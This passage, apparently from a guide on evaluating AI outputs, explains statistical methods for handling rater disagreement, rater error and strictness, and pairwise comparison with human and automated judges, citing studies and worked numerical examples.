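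A person's earlier ratings were more useful. The researchers gave language models a person's ratings of 100 prompts and had the models predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The table shows the models' errors, converted to points on the 100-point scale.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 with no ratings | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with the group's average ratings | 25.4 |
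| GPT-4.1 with a written summary of the person's values | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with the person's own ratings | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 with the person's own ratings | 19.5 |

Personal ratings reduced GPT-4.1's error by almost a quarter compared with average ratings. The written summaries that GPT-4.1 produced from the person's ratings lost much of that benefit. WildGuard, a specialised safety model, did slightly worse than random guessing when it could only call a prompt harmful or harmless, with an error of 40.3. Its error was 36.4 when the researchers used its probabilities.

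An error of nearly 20 points is still large. It is unclear how much lower it could go, because each person apparently rated each prompt only once and might have given different ratings a second time. Some of the improvement may also come from learning whether a person tends to give high or low ratings, rather than which harms they care about.

### Comparing a model with a spread of ratings

Developers can test a model against rater disagreement by asking it to predict either what share of raters will choose each answer (a soft label) or how each rater will answer. The 2025 shared task included both tests.

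The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose A and B call a reply harmful while two other raters call it safe, and a model predicts the reverse for all four. The model predicts the split perfectly but gets every rater wrong. For some items, predicting an average would be even worse. In the shared task's data on paraphrases, four annotators rated the similarity in meaning between "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5. Their ratings were −1, −3, 5 and 4, and the average, 1.25, is more than two points from each of them.

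To score a predicted split, researchers need a measure of distance between two distributions. The first two editions of the shared task used cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ (share of raters choosing an answer × natural log of the predicted share)

Leonardelli and colleagues replaced cross-entropy because earlier research had found that it behaves counterintuitively. One problem is that a perfect prediction on one item can score higher than a poor prediction on another, although lower scores are supposed to be better. If raters split evenly and the model predicts exactly that, cross-entropy is 0.69. If raters all say yes and the model predicts that only 60% will, it is 0.51.

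The 2025 edition used two other measures. Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the actual and predicted shares. Wasserstein distance also takes account of how far apart the answers are, by measuring how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. An item from the sarcasm data shows why this matters. Somebody called Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm as 1, 1, 2 and 3 on a six-point scale. Here are their soft label and two imagined predictions:

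| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| First prediction | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Second prediction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

Both predictions misplace a quarter of the annotators, so their Manhattan distances are the same. But the second puts that quarter at "completely sarcastic", five points from their actual rating, so its Wasserstein distance is five times as large. The organisers therefore used Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale and Manhattan distance for categories.

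With few raters, even a perfect model will look inaccurate. If the public is evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, four randomly chosen raters will be unanimous one time in eight. A model that correctly predicts an even split would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.375 from the judgments of groups of four, and about 0.08 from those of groups of 100. Developers can estimate what distance is achievable by splitting their raters into two random halves and measuring the distance between the halves' judgments. If a model's predictions are as close to one half's judgments as the other half's are, the model is doing about as well as the data can show.

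The shared tasks have covered different subjects in each edition. The first, in 2021, combined language and image tasks, only one of which was subjective. The second, in 2023, covered only subjective topics, such as misogyny and hate speech, and 30 groups submitted predictions. The third and latest, in 2025, widened the range again to include sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one statement follows from another, and drew 15 teams. Several successful entries predicted individual annotators' answers first and then combined the predictions into a soft label. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025) describes training a language model on more than 40 datasets in which annotators often disagreed, then showing it as many of an annotator's past answers as would fit in the prompt. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* that a similar approach gave competitive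 soft labels with ten examples from each annotator.

Automated judges produce a distribution too, since a language model assigns a probability to every rating it could give. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the average rating, weighted by these probabilities, predicted human preferences better than the single most likely rating. That is a good reason to use the probabilities, but they measure the judge's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how people disagree, since a judge can be uncertain about a reply that every rater considers harmful.

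### When more than one answer is reasonable

A soft label treats each rater as having one answer, but Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) that raters often have more than one. For example, a rater may think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers to whether a comment is toxic, depending on the context. Forced choice makes the rater pick one. The alternative is to collect a response set, which contains every answer the rater considers reasonable.

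Suppose two groups of 100 people answer the question "Does the assistant put too much pressure on the user?"

| | Only "yes" is reasonable | Only "no" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Say "yes" under forced choice | Accept "yes" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Second group | 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 90 |

Under forced choice, both groups split 50–50, because the 80 people in the second group who accept both answers choose between them evenly. But whichever answer the developer chooses, half of the first group will reject it, while 90 people in the second group would accept it.

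Guerdan and colleagues break forced-choice ratings down into three parts. The first is interpretation, the response set a rater would give after careful thought. The second is error, which can change that set through inattention. The third is the effect of forced choice, or how raters pick one answer when they accept several. In their notation:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters with each considered response set, and E gives the chance that error turns one set into another. F gives the chance of picking each answer from a given set, and O is the share of raters who end up giving each answer.

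Suppose that 8 of the 80 people in the second group who accept both answers overlook the case for "yes". The group would then report 10 for "yes" only, 18 for "no" only and 72 for both. If people who accept both give the assistant the benefit of the doubt three times out of four, 18 of the 72 say "yes", making 28 with the 10 who accept only "yes". A developer would see 28% support for a criticism that 90% of the group consider reasonable.

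No statistical correction can recover the response sets from the yes-or-no answers alone, even if raters make no errors, because the two groups in the table give identical answers. The simplest solution is to add a "both are reasonable" option and tell raters to use it whenever it applies.

### How forced choice can select the wrong judge

Researchers usually validate an automated judge by checking how often it matches the raters' majority answer. This can favour the wrong judge if people and judges resolve borderline cases differently. Guerdan and colleagues tested this on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with toxicity ratings. They compared five language models as judges, including Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small.

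The original raters had to choose one label, and the available data combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers therefore didn't know how many people in that combined category would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. They tried several assumptions about this number and, for each one, calculated how often a judge would agree with the raters about whether to remove a comment. A comment would be removed if at least half of the raters would accept "toxic".

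| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

Selecting the judge by agreement with the majority gave Claude Sonnet 3.5 every time, because the assumption doesn't affect the forced choices. At 30%, Claude's decisions matched the raters' 55% of the time, compared with 84% for Mistral Small, so the usual method chose a judge that was about 34% worse. The later published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), extends the work to 11 rating tasks and nine language models and reports a largest loss of 31%.

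Both figures are worst cases, and the 34% depends on an assumption about what raters would have said. Guerdan and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Mistral Small accepted "toxic" in 32% and 44% of such cases. But the other three models did so in only 4–11%, and models' responses are weak evidence of how people would respond. The results are better evidence that the choice of judge and the estimated amount of toxicity can both depend on something that forced choice doesn't measure. The toxicity estimate doubled when the assumed share rose from 0% to just 5%.

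Switching to a distance between distributions does not always help. KL divergence, a common choice, gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. With the assumed share at 0%, one order selected Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the other selected Mistral Small, whose decisions matched the raters' only 6% of the time. Guerdan and colleagues recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, which gives the same result in either order.

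In simulations, raters' errors affected the ranking of judges less than forced choice did, largely because those errors affect every judge's results. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one helped more than anything else the researchers varied. When the answer options covered every response set, one rating per item worked as well as three ratings did without such options. These simulations assume that all raters make errors at the same rate and resolve borderline cases in the same way, which is unlikely in practice. In the translation experiment, for instance, a few translators accepted far more of the planted errors than the rest did.

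A developer validating a judge should therefore ask both people and the judge for every answer they consider reasonable. The developer should then compare the share of people who accept each answer with the judge's probability of accepting it, and check whether the share and the probability lead to the same decisions. Whoever is responsible for the policy should set the decision threshold before seeing which judge it favours.

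### Shares need a denominator

With free marking, a rater who leaves a unit unmarked may or may not have judged it. The share of raters who marked the unit therefore means little unless the developer knows who judged it.

Suppose 12 people read the transcript and three mark the flattery. The developer can afford to ask only four of the other nine about it, chosen at random, and two of them endorse the concern. The same answers can produce four different figures:

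| What the developer calculates | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who marked it unprompted | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Raters known to consider it a concern, out of everyone | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Raters known to consider it a concern, out of those who gave a view | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Estimate for all 12 raters | 3 + half of 9 = 7.5 of 12 | 63% |

The first figure counts everyone who didn't mark the flattery as rejecting it as a concern, and the second counts only the five people nobody asked that way. The third is too high because it includes everyone who marked the flattery but fewer than half of those who didn't. The last corrects for this by assuming that all nine people who didn't mark it would answer as did the four who later gave a view. This estimate is still rough because it rests on four answers and assumes that people endorse only what they really consider a concern. The developer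 can test that second assumption with decoys.

Comparing people with an automated judge requires the same care. If the developer asks the judge directly about flattery and it labels the flattery a concern, it will look oversensitive because only 25% of people marked the flattery unprompted, even though an estimated 63% would endorse the concern when asked. A fair test would either show the judge and the raters the same list of units or have both mark the transcript without one.

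## Modelling what each rater notices and how strictly they score

Asking every rater about every unit becomes expensive once there are hundreds of transcripts. A developer who can't afford it can estimate some of the missing answers with a rater model, a statistical model of how an individual rater notices and scores units. The best-known rater model comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) found a way to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records, even when the patients' true answers are unknown.

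### One true answer, several unreliable raters

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each unit has one true answer, which here is whether it is a real concern. Each rater has two rates: how often they mark real concerns, and how often they mark anything else. Suppose 30% of units are real concerns. Rater A marks 80% of the real ones and 10% of the others, while rater B marks 50% and 5%. If A marks a unit and B is silent, the calculation is:

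real concern: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.12

not a real concern: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0665

probability that it is real = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.0665) = 0.64

If B never saw the unit, B's two factors drop out and the probability is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 0.77. B's silence is therefore only weak evidence against the concern, because B misses half of all real concerns.

Leaving C aside, the marks that A and B made in the transcript cover all four possible combinations:

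| Unit | A | B | Probability that it is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | Marked | Marked | 0.97 |
| Flattery | Marked | Silent | 0.64 |
| Disclosed medical detail | Silent | Marked | 0.49 |
| Pressuring tone | Silent | Silent | 0.05 |

In practice, nobody knows the raters' rates beforehand. The EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm starts with guessed rates, calculates probabilities like these, and then uses them as fractional counts to improve the guesses. The four probabilities add up to 2.15, the expected number of real concerns. A marked the first two units, which account for 1.61 of that total, so the new estimate of A's rate is 1.61 / 2.15, or 75% instead of 80%. The algorithm repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

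The marks of two raters alone are not enough to fit this model. It has five unknowns (the share of real concerns and two rates per rater), but the marks supply only three independent proportions. With three raters, there are seven unknowns and seven independent proportions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which had only two language models as raters, started the algorithm from 400 human labels. Even with three raters, a second solution fits the marks equally well, with the real and harmless categories swapped and the raters usually wrong. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, ruled it out with about five known answers per category.

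The model can overrule a majority of raters, as Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) show with an example in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*. Two of three raters choose the first of two answers, but the model gives that answer a probability of only 0.11 because the third rater is more accurate and the second answer is more common. They also applied the model to 45 English words, with up to 25 online workers choosing the sense of each word in about 1,000 sentences. For 42 of the words, the model gave 80% of its chosen senses a probability above 0.99, although trained students had often agreed poorly on the same words. Those probabilities are only as reliable as the model's assumptions, and Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, doubts that the resulting labels have been shown to match those of trained annotators.

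Error rates also help to correct a simple count. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, gives the formula:

share flagged = hit rate × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

If 5% of a model's replies are harmful and a judge has A's rates, the judge will flag 13.5% of all the model's replies. A developer who knows both rates can calculate the 5% from the 13.5%. But comparing two models by the number of replies flagged is fair only if the judge has the same rates for both models. A judge that mistakes garbled replies for harmful ones will make the model that produces more garbled replies look less safe.

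### Where the assumptions fail

The Dawid-Skene model also assumes that raters make their errors independently once the true answer is fixed, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. This is doubtful for free marking, because a subtle harm is easy for everyone to miss. Passonneau and Carpenter describe the same problem in marking names in text, where several annotators tended to overlook the same difficult names. If three raters all missed a subtle harm, the model would count this as three separate pieces of evidence that there was no harm.

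Assuming one true answer is reasonable for the invented statistic, which is a matter of fact, but not for the pressuring tone, on which A and the other two raters hold different views. The model would treat A's minority view as an error and lower its estimate of A's accuracy, which would reduce A's influence on every other unit. Xu and Jurgens describe a 2025 extension, NUTMEG, that estimates a separate answer for each demographic group, but it still does not allow for disagreement within a group.

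### Separating noticing from endorsing

The model also treated A's silence about the medical detail as evidence that the detail was harmless. This lowered the detail's probability in the table from 0.81 to 0.49. But A endorsed the concern on seeing it in the second round, so the silence was an oversight.

Free marking needs a model with two parts:

chance of a mark = chance of noticing the unit × chance of endorsing it once noticed

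First-round marks can't separate how much a rater notices from how strictly they score. A rater who notices 90% of units and endorses half of those will mark 45% of all units, and so will a rater who notices half and endorses 90% of those. Having them read more transcripts won't distinguish them, but a second round will. The table assumes 100 units, and that each rater endorses overlooked units at the same rate as noticed ones.

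| | Attentive but tolerant | Inattentive but easily concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed and marked | 45 | 45 |
| Noticed and rejected | 45 | 5 |
| Overlooked | 10 | 50 |
| Silences endorsed in the second round | 5 of 55 (9%) | 45 of 55 (82%) |

The developer can then work out both chances for each rater. The first rater endorsed 45 + 5 = 50 of the 100 units, a rate of 0.5, and marked 45 of those 50 without prompting, a rate of 0.9. For the second rater, these rates are 0.9 and 0.5.

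In the transcript, A, B and C endorsed concerns in nine of the twelve pairings and had marked six of those nine, which suggests that they notice 67% of what they would endorse. This estimate is too high, because a concern reaches the second round only if somebody noticed it. It is fairer to judge each rater only on concerns that another rater marked. This excludes A's mark for flattery and C's mark for a pressuring tone, which no other rater marked, so the raters marked four of the remaining seven, or 57%. Even this estimate leaves out concerns that all three missed.

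The 57% estimate is only the rate at which raters notice concerns they endorse. They may notice a smaller share of the concerns they reject, since people tend to look for what they care about. The developer can't tell from the data whether B saw the flattery and dismissed it or missed it. The estimate also depends on raters answering sincerely in the second round, which the developer can check with decoys.

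With several hundred units, the developer can let the chance of noticing a unit depend on how attentive the rater is and how conspicuous the unit is. The chance of endorsing it can likewise depend on how readily the rater objects and how serious the unit is. The transcript has only 12 pairings of rater and unit, which is far too few to estimate the 14 quantities this model would require.

### How strictly raters score

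The last part of the model covers the score. Many-facet Rasch models, which John Linacre introduced in 1989, separate the thing a rater scores from the rater's strictness. For severity scores, one version is:

log (chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = seriousness of the unit + strictness of the rater − threshold for score k

Suppose an average rater is equally likely to give a unit a 3 or a 4. A rater with a strictness of 1 is then about 2.7 times as likely to give it a 4 as a 3, and a strictness of −1 reverses those odds. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a similar formula for the quality of summaries, with another term for the aspect that a rater is scoring.

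Whether strictness raises or lowers scores varies between studies. A strict judge of summaries gives low scores, while a strict judge of harm gives high ones. Sachdeva and Boudol's *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses "severity" differently, so that raters with high severity are more reluctant to call a comment hateful.

The model can compare raters who never scored the same unit, provided other raters link them. A scored the invented statistic two points above B, and B scored the medical detail two points above C, so A appears to be the strictest and C the most lenient. But two score differences are very weak evidence. Adding A's two-point difference to B's 5 for the medical detail predicts that A would give it a 7 on a five-point scale. Suppose A sees the detail in the second round and gives it a 4, which is lower than B's score. The Rasch formula would keep the prediction on the scale, but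 it can't make up for having so few shared units.

Sachdeva and Boudol used these models to compare people with language models as raters of hate speech. The human data covered 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators, who answered ten questions about each comment. The researchers built one scale from the human answers and another from the answers of nine language models, and the two scales ranked the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The language models had a relatively higher bar for the most extreme questions, such as whether a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. In a larger group of 33 language models, the more capable ones tended to be less likely to call comments hateful (a correlation of 0.52).

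The same study shows that high agreement can hide a faulty scale. On the question about violence, the language models agreed well, with an alpha of 0.76. But the thresholds between the five answers were out of order, so moving to a more extreme answer did not consistently require a more violent comment.

A single strictness term has limits too. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), the basic model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, and common extensions still assume that a rater's strictness doesn't change with what they are rating or as they work through a batch. A rater who scores privacy breaches harshly and flattery leniently would appear to have average strictness, although their priorities may be the most important thing to know about them.

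### What to do with silence

A developer who wants an average severity for each unit has to decide how to treat raters who didn't mark it. For the medical detail, B gave a 5, C gave a 3, and A didn't mark it. Counting A's missing score as zero gives a mean of 2.67, while leaving A out gives 4.0. If A would have given the detail a 4 after noticing it, the mean of all three scores would also be 4.0, so leaving A out would give the right answer.

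That was partly luck, since A could have given it a 1. Leaving out silence works when raters are silent for reasons unrelated to how serious they would consider the unit. It misleads when they are silent because they think the unit is harmless, as with the flattery, since then only the people most worried about it score it. The last column below uses the second-round answers and counts each rejection as zero, so that all three treatments are comparable.

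| Unit | Silence counted as zero | Silence left out | Second-round answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed medical detail | 2.67 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Pressuring tone | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.67 |
| Flattery | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.67 |

When a rater doesn't mention a unit, treating the score as missing is right for the medical detail, which A had overlooked. For the flattery, the score should count as zero, because B and C both rejected it when they saw it. Neither rule works for the tone, which A rejected but B endorsed and scored 2. No single rule can suit all three units, so the developer needs at least a sample of second-round answers.

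### When the true units are known

Radiologists, too, may mark any number of suspected tumours or other lesions on a scan and rate their confidence in each. Free-response receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis measures how well they do this. A mark close enough to a real lesion is a hit, and any other mark is a false alarm. The analyst then plots the share of lesions found against the number of false alarms per scan, first counting only the most confident marks and then adding less confident ones.

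The same method works for harms that a developer has planted. For example, a rater might read 20 transcripts containing ten planted harms and rate their confidence in each mark from 1 to 5.

| Marks counted | Planted harms found | False alarms | Share found | False alarms per transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 5 only | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Confidence 3 or more | 7 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
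| All marks | 8 | 20 | 0.8 | 1.00 |

A rater who is equally good at finding harms but more cautious about reporting them would stop earlier on this curve, while a more perceptive rater would have a higher curve. The analysis therefore separates the ability to find harms from the willingness to report them. Like F1, it doesn't depend on how much text went unmarked. However, the ratings must measure confidence, and the severity scores in the transcript do not, because a rater can be certain that a slight problem is there.

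The method requires a list of true units, which radiologists can get from biopsies or later scans. Evaluators of AI systems have such a list when they plant the harms themselves, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*. A confidence rating for each behaviour their agent named would be enough to draw a curve. Someone would still have to check the false alarms, since a model can have real problems that nobody planted. Planted harms may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The method doesn't apply to flattery or a pressuring tone, because people disagree about whether there is a concern at all, so there is no list of true units.

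### Predicting individual raters

None of these models uses the content of a text, so they can't predict how a rater would judge a new text, but neural networks can. Xu and Jurgens trace several designs, including two from 2022. In one of these, Davani and colleagues used a network that processes the text in a shared component and has a separate output for each annotator. This keeps every annotator's view, but it scales poorly to thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few texts.

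Gordon and colleagues took a different approach, called jury learning. Their model represents each annotator by a set of numbers learned from that person's labels, combined with demographic details. The developer chooses the mix of people on a jury, and the model predicts each juror's vote. The developer therefore has to decide openly whose judgments count, whereas with a majority vote that depends on who happened to label the data.

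With free marking, these networks have the same weakness as Annotator Policy Models. If the training data record silence as "no concern", the networks predict what a rater would mark rather than what the rater would object to, so the developer has to train them on second-round answers instead.

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that demographic details made no substantial difference to predictions of a person's ratings once the model had an ID number for that person. The team trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict individual ratings in five tasks, including offensiveness and the safety of chatbot conversations, using a dataset of 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people in the United States. Adding each person's age, gender, race and education to the text improved predictions somewhat, but adding the ID improved them much more. The ID also brought the predicted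 spread of ratings closer to the real one on texts that divided people.

The small benefit from demographics was largest for people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, which suggests that the model was mostly using the combination as another ID. For people with common combinations there was no consistent benefit. When Orlikowski and colleagues tested the model on people who were not in its training data, neither demographics nor IDs did appreciably better than the text alone. However, they note that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found in 2023 that demographics helped and IDs did not.

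Asking a model to answer as a member of a demographic group can make its ratings less like that group's. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, with and without a profile such as "woman" or "Black". They scored how similar each model's ratings were to those of real annotators from the group, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a profile, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. For models trained to follow instructions, adding a profile made almost no difference on average, but similarity rose for some groups and fell for others.

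The losses were largest for offensiveness. Asking these models to answer as a Black annotator lowered their similarity to real Black annotators by 0.074. Black annotators rated comments as 0.052 more offensive than average on a scale from 0 to 1, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were only 0.003 above average, but the "woman" profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profiles trigger stereotypes. However, profiles did not similarly worsen results for minority groups on politeness, and they generally helped models that had not had instruction training. All 23 models are small by current standards, with at most 70 billion parameters, although the larger ones responded no better to profiles.

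A developer who wants to know what a particular group thinks of the assistant's tone therefore has to ask people from that group. To predict what a particular rater thinks, the developer needs that rater's earlier judgments. Raters' earlier judgments also gave the best predictions of harm ratings in *PLURIHARMS*.

### How much data each model needs

The number of units matters less than how many of them are informative about each rater. If 30 of 100 units are real concerns and a rater marks 24 of the 30, the estimated hit rate is 80%, give or take 14 percentage points. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take about 250 real concerns, which means more than 800 units if 30% of them are still real concerns.

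When raters have judged few units, a developer can use partial pooling, which moves each rater's estimates towards the group average, furthest for raters with the least data. Paun and colleagues compared six models on four datasets. On the smallest, where a typical rater had labelled 20 items, the ordinary Dawid-Skene model was the worst of the six at predicting held-out labels, and a version with partial pooling was among the best.

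Partial pooling did worse on data from an online language game, where it recovered 89% of the correct labels, compared with 94% for ordinary Dawid-Skene and 88% for a majority vote. Paun and colleagues attribute this to the players, a few of whom were skilled and did most of the work while many others were much less accurate. An average across all the players describes neither group well. The typical player had labelled only 13 items, and the data were too sparse to estimate how difficult each item was.

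The table gives rough requirements. The margins of error are simple calculations that treat judgments as independent, so real projects will usually need more.

| Model | Data it needs | Rough amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | At least three raters per unit, or known answers for some units | 7 to 25 labels per unit in the datasets above |
| Noticing and endorsing | First-round marks and second-round answers from the same raters | 100 silences per rater, to estimate the share endorsed to within 10 points |
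| Strictness | Shared units that link all the raters | 25 shared units, to estimate the gap between two raters to within about half a point if each rater's scores typically vary by one point |
| Free-response ROC | Known units and a confidence rating for each mark | 100 known units, to estimate the share found to within about 8 points |
| Predicting individual raters | Earlier labels from the same people | An average of 41 to 50 per person in four of Orlikowski and colleagues' tasks, and about 350 in the safety task |

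Artstein points out that models requiring many labels per item are practical only for tasks people can do with little training. This makes them impractical for much expert work, such as psychiatrists' reviews of replies about suicide. With three experts and a few dozen transcripts, a developer will learn more by running a second round and reporting the answers directly than by fitting any of these models.

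## Comparing outputs in pairs

A developer without enough data to model each rater's strictness can show raters two outputs and ask which is worse. Strictness doesn't affect this comparison, since someone who scores every output two points above a colleague can still put the outputs in the same order. Raters also don't have to match each other's marks or agree on where a problem begins and ends.

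The method comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed a law of comparative judgment in 1927. He assumed that a person's impression of an item varies a little from one occasion to the next. The more consistently people choose one item over another, the farther apart the two items are. Researchers can therefore use people's choices to place items on a scale without asking anyone for a number.

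### From choices to a scale

Evaluators of AI systems usually build this scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which developers also use to train reward models. It gives each output a strength, which here means how bad the output is:

chance that a rater calls X worse than Y = strength of X / (strength of X + strength of Y)

Suppose a developer has three versions of the assistant's reply, X, Y and Z. Of 20 raters who compare X with Y, 15 call X worse, so X's strength is three times Y's (15/5). Of 20 who compare Y with Z, 12 call Y worse, so Y's strength is 1.5 times Z's (12/8). If Z's strength is 1, Y's is 1.5 and X's is 4.5. The model predicts that 82% of raters would call X worse than Z (4.5/5.5), although nobody has compared those two.

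If 20 raters do compare X with Z and 16 of them call X worse, no strengths fit all three results exactly. Software then finds the strengths that make the actual choices most likely, which are about 4.20 for X, 1.46 for Y and 1 for Z. With these strengths, the expected number of times raters call each output worse equals the actual number, which is 31 for X, 17 for Y and 12 for Z.

### Single ratings and pairs from people

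In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition. Five experts judged each of three types of painting, both scoring the paintings from 1 to 5 and comparing them in pairs, with ties allowed. Agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the gain tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

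The comparisons required 45,900 judgments and the scores only 3,750, but the comparisons kept their advantage when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments. Part of this advantage may come from the coarse scoring scale, since an expert with 50 paintings and five possible scores has to give many paintings the same score.

The gain was smaller in translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two.

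| | Marks, one at a time | Marks, side by side | Choice without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Choosing the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, but agreement was only slightly higher. Marking errors in two translations side by side improved agreement more, probably because translators treated errors that appeared in both more evenly. Their consistency on these shared errors rose from 27% to 68% in Chinese–English and from 45% to 79% in English–German. Some of the gain could come from practice, since the translators had marked single translations a year earlier.

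Song and colleagues think the low tie rate for translations rated one at a time is a fault, because when two equally good translations share an error and the translator overlooks it in only one, their ratings differ. But they also found that simply choosing between two translations could miss subtle differences in quality.

### Single ratings and pairs from automated judges

Automated judges often give unstable scores that bunch near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score replies to 5,000 prompts ten times each. The most consistent models gave their most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B agreed with GPT-4 about which reply was better in 50.1% of pairs and gave both replies the same score in 42.5%. A ten-point scale reduced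 ties to 27.1%.

Comparing outputs directly can make judgments more reliable. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two judges agreed 75% of the time on which of two pieces of advice was better when they scored each separately, and 88% of the time when they compared each with a reference written by a person. The comparisons also matched people's majority ranking somewhat better (73%, against 63–69%). *Elo-Evolve* (2026) estimates that a judge's comparisons were 4.5 times less noisy than its scores, although the judge picked the better output only 55% of the time when the two were close in quality.

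But comparisons did worse when Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested whether style could sway a judge (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025). They rewrote the reply a judge had rejected, making it more assertive, wordy or flattering without changing its content. The judge switched to the rewritten reply in about 35% of cases when comparing the two replies directly, and in about 9% when scoring them separately. When two replies followed their instructions equally well, judges declared a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons, but gave the replies identical scores in 85–93% of cases when scoring them separately.

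A judge that gives most replies the same score will look accurate when the replies are equally good and inaccurate when they aren't, which explains some, but not all, of the difference between these studies. When Tripathi and colleagues made a reply that broke its instructions sound more assertive, separate scores still usually identified the better reply, but comparisons did so much less often. The four judges were open models from 2024, so current models may be harder to sway. Even so, a developer testing for flattery shouldn't rely on comparisons if flattery can sway the judge's choice.

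Judges can also favour a reply because of whether it appears first or second. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that three open models reversed their choice on 24–45% of pairs when the replies swapped places, so a judge should see every pair in both orders. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that many such reversals do little harm. When two outputs have nearly equal strengths, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that each will be chosen about half the time. In their test on school reading texts, GPT-5.4-mini repeated its choice for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter.

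Across six judges and two collections of texts, consistency on distant pairs strongly predicted whether a judge's ranking matched people's (a correlation of 0.90). Consistency on all pairs predicted this less well (0.56, not statistically significant). None of the judges produced a cycle, in which X is worse than Y, Y worse than Z, and Z worse than X. Groups of raters can produce cycles even when every member is consistent.

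### How a conflict disappears

A rater who says that X is worse than Y does not say in what respect. Suppose X, Y and Z all contain invented figures, private details and pressure on the user, but to different degrees:

| | Accuracy | Privacy | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Worst | Least bad | Middle |
| Y | Middle | Worst | Least bad |
| Z | Least bad | Middle | Worst |

Rater A judges outputs by accuracy, rater B by privacy and rater C by pressure. From worst to least bad, A ranks the outputs X, Y, Z; B ranks them Y, Z, X; and C ranks them Z, X, Y.

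| Which is worse? | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y | X | Y | X | X, 2 to 1 |
| Y or Z | Y | Y | Z | Y, 2 to 1 |
| Z or X | X | Z | Z | Z, 2 to 1 |

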